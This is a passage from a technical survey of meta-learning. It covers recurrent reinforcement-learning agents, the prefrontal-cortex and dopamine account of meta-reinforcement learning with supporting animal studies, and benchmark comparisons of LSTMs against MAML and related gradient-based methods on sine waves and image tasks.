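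With ten attempts, the trained GRU collected an average total reward of 156.2. The best standard algorithm, which adds a bonus for situations and actions it has rarely tried, collected 150.2. The GRU kept its lead up to 50 attempts but fell behind at 100, where it collected 1,913.7 and the best standard algorithm, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, collected 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to a shortage of data, because ten attempts give only 100 steps and a full description of the process needs 140 numbers. Training for exactly ten attempts can teach the agent to stop exploring sooner. They again suspected that the GRU fell behind later because the outer loop had become too hard.

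They then moved to mazes that the agent saw only as camera images. Each maze was a 5 × 5 grid with a target in a random place, and the agent had two attempts of up to 250 steps. After training on 1,000 layouts, it reached the target in an average of 52.4 steps on its first attempt at a new maze and 39.1 on its second, with success rates above 99% on both. It also transferred to 9 × 9 mazes, where the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

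Wang and colleagues adapted a task from the psychologist Harry Harlow that required the agent to learn about objects it had never seen. In 1949 Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The objects changed sides at random, and after several choices Harlow replaced them with a new pair. With enough practice the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object in a new pair was right. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the agent saw photographs on a simulated screen and selected one by turning its view towards it. The test used 1,000 photographs that had not appeared in training. With each new pair, a successful agent always picked the rewarded photograph from its second choice onwards.

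With the best settings, only 26% of training runs reached top performance with a single LSTM, and 43% with two stacked LSTMs. The task is also simpler than it may seem, because the agent only has to remember one picture and whether it brought a reward, and the frozen weights can hold the rule for using that memory.

### The two-step task

The drifting bandits showed that an inner algorithm can have a different step size from the outer one. Wang and colleagues tested whether the inner algorithm could also be a different kind of algorithm, using the two-step task, which psychologists had designed to separate model-free from model-based behaviour.

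In the 2016 version, the agent starts each round by choosing between two actions. Action 1 leads to place A with probability 0.75 and to place B with probability 0.25, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes from task to task. If a simple model-free learner takes action 2, lands in A, the less likely outcome, and receives a reward, it becomes more likely to repeat action 2 because a reward followed it. A model-based learner in the same situation switches to action 1, which leads to A more often.

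The LSTM switched, and its choices showed the full model-based pattern. Model-free training had produced behaviour that psychologists usually interpret as model-based. If that interpretation is right, an outer loop without planning can produce an inner algorithm that plans. This possibility later contributed to a dispute on AI safety forums about whether such networks perform search.

A simpler explanation is that the network followed a fixed rule and did not look ahead. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already raised this possibility for the task in general, showing by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the transition probabilities were the same in every task, so the weights could store the rule: after rewards in A choose action 1, after rewards in B choose action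 2. An agent with that rule only needs to remember where it was last rewarded. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked this way.

One remedy is to reverse the task's transition probabilities from time to time, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, so that the common route to A becomes the rare one. A fixed rule from places to actions then stops working, but an agent that tracks the transitions can still plan. Success on this version would show that the agent uses knowledge of the transitions, but not whether it compares options internally.

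### Agents that run experiments

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, applied the same design to cause and effect. Observation and intervention can support different conclusions from the same number. Suppose that age affects both exercise and heart health. Observing how much someone exercises gives information about their age, and so about their heart, beyond anything the exercise does. Assigning someone an amount of exercise gives no information about their age. Written out, with $E$ for exercise, $H$ for health and $A$ for age, the two predictions are

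$$
p(H \mid E) = \sum_A p(H \mid E, A)\,p(A \mid E), \qquad p_{\text{set}}(H \mid E) = \sum_A p(H \mid E, A)\,p(A)
$$

where the subscript marks the case in which someone sets $E$ from outside.

Each task was a random causal network of five variables, in which one variable could raise another, lower it or have no effect on it. One variable, which had no causes of its own, was hidden from the agent. The agent, an LSTM with 192 units, had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one visible variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward. On average, choosing at random earns −1.25 and merely avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, the agent has to predict the effects of the change. The test used 408 causal networks that differed from all those in training, even after relabelling the variables.

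Some agents could only observe. They chose a variable and saw a sample in which it happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared these agents with a calculation that used the exact value of every correlation but treated the final intervention, which set one variable to −5, as an observation. The agents earned more reward than this calculation, but only when the variable set to −5 had a cause of its own, which is when observation and intervention lead to different predictions. So correlations alone cannot explain the agents' choices.

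Other agents could set variables themselves during the information steps. Overall they did only marginally better than the observers (p = 0.06), but they did clearly better when the hidden variable influenced both the changed variable and others, where observation generally cannot determine the effects of the change. A third group had to work out what would have happened in the last information step if the intervention had been different. These agents benefited from remembering the random noise in that step, but only when the noise determined which variable had the highest value.

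In all three settings, agents that chose what to observe or change did better than agents whose choices the researchers randomised. The LSTM had therefore learned to gather useful data as well as to interpret it. The evidence, which consists of the agents' rewards and choices, does not show whether the LSTM builds an internal causal graph or uses a learned shortcut that gives the right answers for the small causal networks tested.

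### The dopamine proposal

The standard theory of reward learning in the brain resembles the outer loop. Some neurons signal a reward prediction error like $\delta_t$ by releasing the chemical dopamine, which strengthens or weakens synapses, the connections between neurons. Two groups of findings fit this theory badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carry information about recent actions, rewards and the values of options, as if that region ran its own learning procedure. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure, which a simple model-free learner should not have.

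In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that dopamine-driven learning trains a second learning system in the brain. In their account, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it form a recurrent network, and dopamine slowly adjusts its synapses. Over many related tasks, this training produces a second learning procedure that runs in the network's activity. The synapses would correspond to the weights of an LSTM, and the neural activity to its state.

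The paper supports the proposal with six simulations, all based on the same LSTM design and tested with frozen weights:

- On a task in which monkeys chose between two targets with changing payouts, the LSTM chose in similar proportions to the monkeys. Its units carried the previous action, the previous reward and the current value, as prefrontal neurons do.
- In a bandit game that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the LSTM learned faster in the volatile ones, as people do. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Its inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer one, which was 0.00005.
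- When a rewarded and an unrewarded target swapped roles, experience with one target immediately changed the prediction error for the other. Dopamine neurons in monkeys show the same effect. In the model it arises because the value estimate in $\delta_t$ comes from the recurrent network, which has learned that the two targets swap together.
- On a two-step task, the model's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and had no relation to those of a model-free one.
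- On Harlow's task, the learning curves resembled the monkeys'. They are averages over the 14 networks out of 50 that reached top performance.
- In an experiment on animals, blocking dopamine when a lever paid out made the animals choose that lever less. The model reproduced this when it received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward and the researchers lowered that input.

The last simulation gives dopamine a second role, as a source of information about recent rewards. Altering the dopamine signal gave the network false information about those rewards without changing any weights. Such experiments are usually interpreted as showing that the manipulation alters synapses.

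Wang and colleagues extended their 2016 analysis of the two-step task by examining the influence of rewards and transitions over the five preceding rounds, and the pattern ruled out one alternative model-free mechanism. They acknowledged that most of their simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, and that the simulations were designed to reproduce the qualitative form of each finding rather than fit the data in detail. Six matches of this kind make the theory plausible, but other theories might match the same findings. The paper therefore offered predictions, including that disrupting dopamine during early training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing.

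### Evidence from mice and rats

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the core of the proposal, that slow learning happens in synapses and fast learning in activity. Mice chose between two water spouts, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, the mice became better at following the changes. The researchers could block the strengthening of synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, by using light to inhibit an enzyme that the process needs.

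Blocking it after every choice for 30 sessions made mice improve more slowly across sessions than control mice. In mice that were already experts, the same treatment had no detectable effect on choice-by-choice learning. The researchers then silenced the region's activity in about 13% of trials, and the experts largely stopped using their reward history in those trials. The theory predicts this combination of results, which parallels the frozen-weights test on a network.

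The groups were small, with five mice in each arm of the synapse experiment, and forms of synaptic change that do not need the enzyme could still have contributed to fast learning. The experiment also did not show that dopamine supplies the training signal. The comparison networks used ordinary recurrent units, so the parallel does not depend on neurons resembling LSTM cells.

Dopamine's role is most in doubt. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice on a two-step task. Dopamine activity reflected values that the mice had inferred from the structure of the task, as in the 2018 simulations. But while real rewards strongly influenced the mice's later choices, activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not.

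This result is evidence against the idea that dopamine carries reward information to the fast system, at least in this task. It is compatible with the main version of the 2018 model, in which that information can come through the senses, for example from the taste of juice. The alternative model from Blanco-Pozo and colleagues is a more serious challenge. In their model, the cortex learns to track the hidden condition of the task by predicting observations, and reward prediction errors train only the basal ganglia, deeper structures that learn values and actions. The model reproduced their data, so a fast learning system in the cortex might arise without being trained by dopamine.

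Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, tracked the change in activity as it happened. Four rats foraged among three patches with two reward ports each. After the rats had learned to find the best patch, the researchers added a rule that staying in a patch cut the chance of reward at the next port by 80%, and leaving the patch restored it. Within about a week, the rats began to leave a good patch briefly and return, even when the visit elsewhere had been rewarded.

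Recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex showed that individual neurons carried value information about as strongly at the end of training as at the beginning, but the pattern across the population had changed. The researchers could read the value of switching patches from the neurons' joint activity. Early in training, a reward on entering a patch lowered this value. Later, the value rose despite the reward, as it should if the rat expects the patch to run down. In three of the four rats, the value also came to drop more sharply on entry to a new patch, before any outcome was known. The activity had come to reflect the rule, but the study did not examine synapses, so it cannot show what produced the change.

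### Where recurrent agents stand now

In neuroscience, the recurrent design of 2016 remains a leading model of fast reward learning. Sun and colleagues still treat its division of learning between synapses and activity as a key hypothesis to test. In AI it is one of several methods. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) also uses the term meta-reinforcement learning for gradient-based methods such as MAML, and transformers can also learn from a history of actions and rewards.

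A recurrent agent can change its behaviour after a single reward, whereas a gradient-based method such as MAML first has to collect experience and then adjust the agent's weights. But the recurrent agent depends on the learning procedure that training put into its weights. The agents that had learned to rely on correlated levers did worse when the correlation disappeared, and with frozen weights they had no other learning rule to use.

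Training such a procedure over long tasks is still difficult. Duan and colleagues identified the outer loop as the bottleneck in 2016 and expected very long tasks to need better architectures too. Yom criticises gradient training over long runs for self-modifying networks, but the criticism applies equally to an agent whose early exploration increases its reward only thousands of steps later.

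## 2016 to 2023: LSTMs against gradient-based meta-learners on sine waves and images

A recurrent agent has to acquire its whole learning procedure through meta-training, while a gradient-based meta-learner starts with gradient descent and uses meta-training to prepare the weights for it. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, MAML, which works with any network that gradient descent can train. In comparisons, an LSTM learned sine waves from a few examples better than MAML did, but LSTMs have done much worse on images.

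### MAML's two loops

For each task $i$, MAML starts from shared weights $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps on the support set. With a single step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights are

$$
\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(f_\theta)
$$

This is the inner loop. The outer loop measures how well each adapted network does on its query set, and moves the shared starting weights, with step size $\beta$, to reduce the total loss:

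$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(f_{\theta'_i})
$$

The program then discards the adapted weights and draws new tasks. After meta-training only the inner loop runs.

The outer formula evaluates the loss at the adapted weights but differentiates it with respect to the starting weights, so the derivative must account for the gradient step in between. The scalar task $y = wx$ can illustrate this, with half the squared error as the loss and $x = 1$ in every example. If $w$ is 1 in one task and 3 in another, and the shared start is 0, one step with $\alpha = 0.2$ takes the estimate to 0.2 on the first task and 0.6 on the second. The remaining errors are 0.8 and 2.4. Raising the start raises each adapted estimate by 0.8 times as much, because the step removes a fifth of any error. The derivative of the total query loss is therefore −0.8 × (0.8 + 2.4),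 or −2.56, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the start moves up to 0.256. After many rounds it settles at 2, halfway between the two values of $w$. In a deep network, the starting weights also determine which features a gradient step can change, so they can encode far more than an average of the tasks' solutions.

The factor of 0.8 comes from a second derivative of the loss, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. A first-order version of MAML treats the factor as 1. Finn and colleagues found that this version ran about 33% faster and was almost as accurate on photographs. With one example per class, it scored 48.1%, compared with 48.7% for full MAML.

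Their paper also introduced the sine-wave benchmark. Each task is a function $y = a\sin(x - p)$, with an amplitude $a$ between 0.1 and 5, a phase $p$ between 0 and $\pi$, and inputs between −5 and 5. An ordinary network trained on all these waves can at best learn their average, which is about $-1.6\cos x$, and it adapted badly when fine-tuned on a few points from one wave. MAML was trained to do well after one gradient step on ten examples, but it could also adapt from five. It could reconstruct the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, so its starting weights must have captured something of the periodic shape. It also kept improving over more gradient steps than it had been trained for.

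In reinforcement learning, a single update was often enough to change a simulated animal's direction or speed. For most of the paper's running tasks, that update came after 20 attempts of 200 actions each, or about 4,000 actions.

### A plain LSTM and one with an external memory

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, by Santoro and colleagues, was the first prominent test of LSTMs on images and came a year before MAML. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with about 20 drawings of each character. The network received a series of drawings of a few characters and had to label each drawing before receiving the correct label at the next step.

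They compared a plain LSTM with a network that also had a separate memory, a table $M$ of 128 rows with 40 numbers each. To read from the table, the network produces a key $k$, compares it with every row and takes a weighted average:

$$
r = \sum_i w_i M_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(k, M_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(k, M_j))}
$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The network writes new material either to the row it has used least or to the one it has just read. A row that holds an earlier drawing and its label can therefore survive until a similar drawing appears. In an LSTM, by contrast, every new input passes through the same gates and can disturb what the cells hold.

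The simplest version had five characters and five possible labels. A harder version used five-letter strings as labels, with 3,125 possibilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, after 100,000 training episodes, for the second, fifth and tenth drawings of each unfamiliar character.

| Task | Network | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters, 5 labels | Plain LSTM | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
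| 5 characters, 5 labels | LSTM with memory | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| 5 characters, string labels | Plain LSTM | 9.0 | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| 5 characters, string labels | Feed-forward network with memory | 8.0 | 30.9 | 46.8 |
| 5 characters, string labels | LSTM with memory | 69.5 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| 15 characters, string labels | Plain LSTM | 2.2 | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| 15 characters, string labels | LSTM with memory | 62.6 | 88.7 | 95.3 |

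Human volunteers scored 57.3%, 81.4% and 92.4% on the simplest version. The plain LSTM did learn, scoring above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels, but it stopped improving after about the fifth drawing.

The memory was not enough by itself either. A feed-forward network, which carries no state of its own, reached 46.8% with the memory on the tenth drawing in the task with five characters and string labels. That was well above the plain LSTM's 25.5%, but only half the score of the LSTM with memory. The delayed labels probably explain the shortfall, because a network has to keep a drawing for one step before it can store it with its label.

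The external memory consists of activations, and the weights stayed frozen during the test, so these results support learning with fixed weights. They are evidence only against the plain LSTM as a way to store what has been learned. Even that evidence is incomplete because, as Huisman and colleagues later pointed out, the paper does not report how the researchers tuned the plain LSTM or how many layers it had.

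Finn and colleagues then compared MAML with the published scores of the memory-augmented network. Using a network without convolutions (layers that scan an image for local patterns), MAML reached 89.7% with one example per character and 97.5% with five, against 82.8% and 94.9% for the memory-augmented network. The comparison is loose because the 94.9% is for the fifth drawing of a character, when the network had seen only four labelled ones. The two groups also divided the characters differently, and the memory-augmented network had to classify drawings while the examples were still arriving.

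Convolutions raised MAML's own scores to 98.7% and 99.9%, so the part of a network that processes the image can matter more than the way it learns. *Differentiable plasticity* (2018) lists a one-example score of 99.07% for SNAIL, which applies convolutions and attention to the sequence of examples. SNAIL also learns new characters in its activations, without gradient steps, and did at least as well as MAML here.

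### What the two approaches can represent

Finn and Levine (2017) showed in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that a single gradient step of MAML can approximate any continuous function of the support set and the query, as long as the order of the examples does not matter. This requires a deep enough network with suitable starting weights. For such functions, MAML is no more limited than a recurrent network, which can compute anything from its examples, even though MAML's inner loop can only follow the gradient.

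The proof constructs such a network. A gradient step on one example changes a weight matrix by the product of two lists, an error signal and an input, which is a very restricted change. The construction therefore chains $N$ matrices together so that their changes add up. After one step on $K$ examples, the output for a query $x^*$ has the form

$$
\hat{y} = h\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, e(y_k)\, \kappa_i(x_k, x^*)\Big)
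$$

The function $\kappa_i$ compares a support input with the query, $e(y_k)$ encodes the answer, $A_i$ puts that answer in a particular position, and $h$ is an ordinary network that takes the sum as input. In the proof, each $\kappa_i$ is 1 for one combination of rounded support input and rounded query, and 0 for all others. The sum therefore works as a table of the examples, from which $h$ can compute the prediction that the desired learning procedure would make.

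The theorem requires that the answer $y$ can be recovered from the gradient of the loss. When the prediction is 0, the gradient of half the squared error is $-y$, which gives the answer exactly. The gradient of the absolute error gives only the sign of $y$, so the theorem does not cover that loss.

A large enough recurrent network can also approximate any of these functions, including ones that depend on order, so neither approach has an advantage in principle on tasks where order doesn't matter. But the theorem doesn't show which procedures meta-training will find, and its construction is far too inefficient to resemble a trained network. Finn and Levine did find that MAML benefited from depth in practice. Deeper networks learned cubic polynomials from 40 examples better than shallow networks with the same number of weights.

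They also tested tasks outside the training range. They trained on the usual sine waves and tested on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from $\pi$ to $2\pi$, and they tested Omniglot learners on stretched or slanted characters. MAML performed about as well as its competitors within the training range and deteriorated less outside it. A plausible reason is that a gradient step reduces the error on whatever examples it is given, even if they come from a wave of amplitude 8, whereas a learned mapping from examples to predictions has no built-in tendency to do this outside its training range.

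Finn and Levine concluded that gradient-based learners generalise more widely than "recurrent" ones, but they compared them with SNAIL and MetaNet, neither of which is a plain LSTM. MetaNet adapts to a task by generating fast-changing weights. SNAIL is not recurrent in the usual sense, since it looks back over the whole sequence with convolutions and attention instead of carrying a state forward. The result is a reason to expect LSTMs to do badly outside their training range, but it does not test them directly.

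### The comparison of 2023

Huisman and colleagues tested a plain LSTM on the benchmarks used to develop MAML. For the sine waves, they kept the original ranges of amplitude and phase. They trained each learner on 70,000 tasks and validated it on 1,000 others after every 2,500 training tasks. They then tested the best version of each learner on 2,000 tasks, each with 50 query points.

They tuned the LSTM with five examples per task, trying 20 random configurations with one to four layers and up to 40 units per layer. They tuned MAML in the same way, then tried different network sizes to avoid limiting it with too few weights. MAML did worse with networks larger than the one in the table. The table shows the mean squared error on new waves, with 95% confidence intervals. The outer-product LSTM is their own redesign, discussed below.

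| | MAML | LSTM | Outer-product LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 5 examples | 0.18 ± 0.009 | 0.04 ± 0.002 | 0.11 ± 0.009 |
| Error with 10 examples | 0.033 ± 0.003 | 0.010 ± 0.001 | 0.008 ± 0.001 |
| Error with 20 examples | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.000 | 0.003 ± 0.000 |
| Number of weights | 17,018 | 20,201 | 18,107 |

A learner that always predicted the average wave, without seeing any examples, would have an error of about 3.0, so all three learners had removed at least 94% of that error after five examples. The LSTM's error was less than a quarter of MAML's with five examples and less than a third with ten, but MAML was slightly better with twenty. The paper's general claim that the LSTM outperforms MAML on sine waves therefore holds only with five or ten examples.

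Going from five examples to twenty cut MAML's error by a factor of 36 and the LSTM's by a factor of about 6. One plausible explanation is that the LSTM has learned a good but imprecise way to estimate a sine wave, and more data cannot remove the imprecision. MAML fits the points directly, so its error falls as the points cover more of the range. The tuning may also have contributed to the difference, since it used only five examples per task.

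### How much the sine result shows

A sine wave of this family is an easy thing to learn. It has only two unknowns, and a standard identity turns them into the coefficients of a linear formula:

$$
a\sin(x - p) = A\sin x + B\cos x, \qquad A = a\cos p, \quad B = -a\sin p
$$

The value at $x = 0$ is $B$ and the value at $x = \pi/2$ is $A$, so those two examples determine the whole wave. Almost any other two inputs would also work, because the data contain no noise. A learner that knew the form of the function would have no error after two examples. After five, both the LSTM and MAML still had some error, though the LSTM had much less.

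The LSTM in the table also differs from the ones in earlier experiments. It does not read the examples one after another. Instead, it processes each example separately from the same starting state and averages the resulting states:

$$
s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_\theta(x_i, y_i;\, s_t)
$$

where $s$ is the hidden state and cell state together, $M$ is the number of support examples and $m_\theta$ is one step of the LSTM. It can go over the support set more than once, starting each time from the last average. With a single pass, it is close to an ordinary network that encodes each example, averages the codes and then reads the query, and its recurrent connections have little to do.

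Averaging suits the sine waves unusually well, because fitting $A$ and $B$ by least squares requires only the averages of $\sin^2 x$, $\sin x\cos x$, $y\sin x$ and $y\cos x$ over the examples. Forty units are more than enough to hold these four numbers. The LSTM may have learned something like this, but Huisman and colleagues did not examine its state on the sine waves, so their result doesn't show what method it used.

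The averaging does not seem to explain the LSTM's lead over MAML at five examples. When the researchers fed the support set in order, the errors on sine waves were similar or somewhat higher. In another experiment, the network received each input with the previous answer, as in the 2001 work, a format that requires the examples to have an order. The error was between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on what else the network received, and even the highest of these is a third of MAML's.

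The test waves came from the same ranges as the training waves, so the LSTM could also use what it had learned about likely amplitudes and phases as a prior. Huisman and colleagues did not test the LSTM on larger amplitudes, where Finn and Levine's results suggest that MAML might have had the advantage.

### Other gradient-based learners

MAML is also only one gradient-based method, and an early one. Meta-SGD, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2017, learns a separate step size for every weight along with the starting weights:

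$$
\theta' = \theta - \boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot \nabla_\theta L^{\text{support}}(f_\theta)
$$

The step size can be near zero for a weight that should stay the same on every task and large for one that encodes the amplitude. *Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Learned Layerwise Metric and Subspace* (2018) goes further by learning the directions in which the inner loop may change each layer's weights. Its method, the MT-net, had lower errors than MAML and Meta-SGD on sine waves.

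These errors cannot be compared with the LSTM's, because the waves in that test, which follow the original Meta-SGD experiments, also vary in frequency, between 0.8 and 1.2. They have three unknowns instead of two, and the linear formula no longer applies, because $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ would have to change with the task. *Meta-learning the Learning Trends Shared Across Tasks* (2020) compared a new method with MAML, Meta-SGD and the MT-net at 5, 10 and 20 examples, and found that it fitted the waves more closely than MAML and Meta-SGD. None of these comparisons includes a plain LSTM.

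The closest match in protocol comes from the same laboratory. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2021), in *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients*, used the same family of waves and the same numbers of training, validation and test tasks. They began with a puzzle about an earlier method by Ravi and Larochelle, the meta-learner LSTM. In spite of its name, this LSTM does not read the examples. It receives the gradients of a second network and works out how to change that network's weights, which it keeps in its cell state:

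$$
c_{t+1} = f_t \odot c_t + i_t \odot \big(-\nabla L(c_t)\big)
$$

When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is $\alpha$, the LSTM's update is gradient descent, so the method can do everything that MAML does. In the results that Finn and colleagues collected, however, it scored lower than MAML on photographs, with 43.4% against 48.7% for one example per class and 60.6% against 63.1% for five. Meta-training had failed to find a procedure that the network could represent, as it had when the GRU did worse than the Gittins index on long bandit games.

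The 2021 paper replaced the LSTM with a feed-forward network that turns gradients into weight changes. This method, TURTLE, beat both MAML and the meta-learner LSTM on sine waves with five examples. It needed second derivatives, which MAML can do without, because the first-order version ignores how early weight changes affect the gradients the network receives later. When the researchers also gave the meta-learner LSTM second derivatives and unprocessed gradients, its accuracy on photographs rose from 45% to 48% with one example and from 61% to 63% with five. This put it about level with MAML, so much of its earlier deficit came from how it had been trained.

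The paper presents the sine results as graphs, and the 2023 comparison leaves out TURTLE, so it is unclear whether the LSTM, which beat MAML, would also beat TURTLE, the better gradient-based method. On photographs, TURTLE beat MAML by only about one percentage point.

More recent papers have used the benchmark to study other questions. *Reevaluating Meta-Learning Optimization Algorithms Through Contextual Self-Modulation* (2024) compared MAML with CAVIA, which adapts a small set of inputs to the network and leaves the other weights unchanged. It used the original amplitudes and phases, between 250 and 12,500 training tasks, and 1, 5 or 100 inner gradient steps. A new version of CAVIA with 100 steps had the lowest error at every number of tasks, so the method and the number of inner steps can affect error among gradient-based meta-learners. *Fast and Robust* (2025), which studies how to select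 training tasks, includes the sine waves as "a toy example" and describes each one only by its amplitude and phase.

### From sine waves to images

Huisman and colleagues next tested the LSTM on image tasks with five classes each, drawn from two datasets. On Omniglot, all the learners used networks without convolutions. On miniImageNet, which consists of small colour photographs of objects, every learner received features from the same type of four-layer convolutional network. The table shows percentage accuracy on new classes, with one or five examples per class.

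| Learner | Omniglot, 1 | Omniglot, 5 | miniImageNet, 1 | miniImageNet, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 84.1 | 93.5 | 48.6 | 63.0 |
| Prototypical network | 83.6 | 93.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 |
| LSTM | 72.6 | 84.8 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Outer-product LSTM | 84.3 | 91.8 | 51.9 | 67.9 |

The LSTM learned Omniglot's characters moderately well but stayed at chance on miniImageNet's photographs, even though it had ample weights and tuning. The tuning favoured large networks, with 13.5 million weights for Omniglot and 55.9 million for miniImageNet, compared with about 248,000 and 121,000 for MAML. The researchers tried 100 LSTM configurations on Omniglot and 130 on miniImageNet, but used published settings for MAML. They therefore described the comparison with MAML as illustrative, though the unequal effort should have helped the LSTM.

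An accuracy of 20% is no better than chance, so the network had learned nothing useful from its examples. Finn and colleagues reported that a simple method that finds the most similar labelled photograph scored 41% with one example per class. An LSTM that had learned to make even rough comparisons of this kind would have done better than chance, so meta-training must have failed almost completely.

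A prototypical network averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The averages are activations, and the network's weights stay frozen on a new task. It did slightly better than MAML on photographs and about as well on characters, so the LSTM's failure does not show that learning from images requires changes to the weights. The LSTM that averages over its support set could in principle have learned a similar procedure, but it did not.

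### Two suspected faults and a redesign

Huisman and colleagues suspected that two features of the LSTM hurt its performance. First, its state depends on the order of the examples, although a support set has no meaningful order. With a forget gate of 0.9, for instance, the first of five examples would count 0.66 times as much as the last. An LSTM can avoid this by holding the gate at one and adding up its inputs, but it has to learn to do so.

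Averaging over the examples removes order dependence by design, and it helped a lot on Omniglot. When the LSTM read the examples in order, some training runs never rose above chance, while others began to improve only after a long delay and were still improving when training ended. Giving it more examples per class did not help. The averaging LSTM learned in every run and got better with more examples, even with settings the researchers had chosen for the ordered version. But it still did poorly on photographs, so order dependence cannot be the whole explanation for the LSTM's poor results.

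The second suspected fault is that the LSTM has to use the same state to represent the current image and to run the learning procedure. These jobs may need different networks. Given good convolutional features, one simple layer may be enough to represent an image, while a good learning procedure may need several. Extra layers could distort the features, but a single layer could be too simple for the learning procedure. A large enough LSTM could divide its units between the two jobs, but it would have to learn this division during training.

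The outer-product LSTM separates them. An ordinary network processes the images, and an LSTM changes its weight matrices as the task is learned. For layer $\ell$, with matrix $H^{(\ell)}$ and $M$ support examples, the update is

$$
H^{(\ell)}_{t+1} = H^{(\ell)}_t + \frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{h^{(\ell)}_i \big(a^{(\ell-1)}_i\big)^{\top}}{\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}_i \big(a^{(\ell-1)}_i\big)^{\top}\big\rVert}
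$$

Here $a^{(\ell-1)}_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, $h^{(\ell)}_i$ is the LSTM's output, and $\gamma$ is a step size. The product of the two lists is a matrix, and dividing it by its size keeps the updates stable. The update has the same form as the correction in the scalar example, except that the LSTM's output replaces the error.

At the last layer, the LSTM receives the network's prediction and the correct answer. At earlier layers, it receives the activation and a signal passed back from the layer above, much as in backpropagation. It receives no gradients. All units with the same activation function share one small LSTM, which keeps the number of weights low. If the LSTM's output matched the error signal of backpropagation, the updates would follow the gradient, apart from the rescaling. If it passed on the correct label, one update would store a scaled average of each class's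 features, as a prototypical network does.

The matrices $H$ change during a task and return to their starting values for the next one, so they are part of the state, even though the network uses them as weights. Schmidhuber's self-modifying network of 1993 also blurred the distinction between state and weights. The outer-product LSTM meta-learns a starting network, as MAML does, but it also learns the procedure that changes that network, as recurrent meta-learners do.

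On sine waves, the outer-product LSTM did worse than the plain LSTM with five examples, but with twenty it beat both the plain LSTM and MAML. On photographs, it raised accuracy from chance to slightly above that of MAML and the prototypical network. The results were closer against newer gradient-based methods. The best of these, SAP, scored 53.0% and 67.6% on miniImageNet, compared with 51.9% and 67.9% for the outer-product LSTM. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, MAML scored 74.8% with five examples per class, compared with 73.1% for the outer-product LSTM.

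The researchers also trained each learner on one set of photographs and tested it on the other. The outer-product LSTM had the highest average in all four tests, beating the best competitor by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Most of these leads were no larger than the variation between training runs. The plain LSTM still performed at chance when trained on objects and tested on birds, and its training on birds did not finish within the two-day limit.

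To see what the new method had learned, they compared its weight changes on miniImageNet with those of gradient descent and of a prototypical classifier. Early in meta-training, the direction of the changes quickly became more similar to that of gradient descent, then less similar for a while, then more similar again. It also became more similar to that of the prototypical classifier. The learned procedure thus resembles both in this respect, but a similar average direction does not show that it carries out either one.

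The redesign's success is consistent with the diagnosis of entangled jobs but doesn't prove it, because the outer-product LSTM differs from the plain one in several ways. It multiplies learned signals by inputs, passes information back through the layers and has far fewer weights to train. On photographs it changed only the final layer, which makes the learning problem much smaller. The matrix it updates there also gives it a different kind of memory from an LSTM's cells, and other work from 2022 onwards attributes the failure of LSTMs on images to too little state.

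## 2018 to 2021: what the inner algorithm computes

Low benchmark error does not show which procedure a recurrent network runs in its state. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues worked out that if meta-training succeeds completely, this procedure should make the same predictions as Bayes' rule, with the task distribution as the prior. Later tests on LSTMs and transformers mostly agree with this on simple tasks from the training distribution, but agree less on unfamiliar tasks and on how the networks store what they have learned.

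### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

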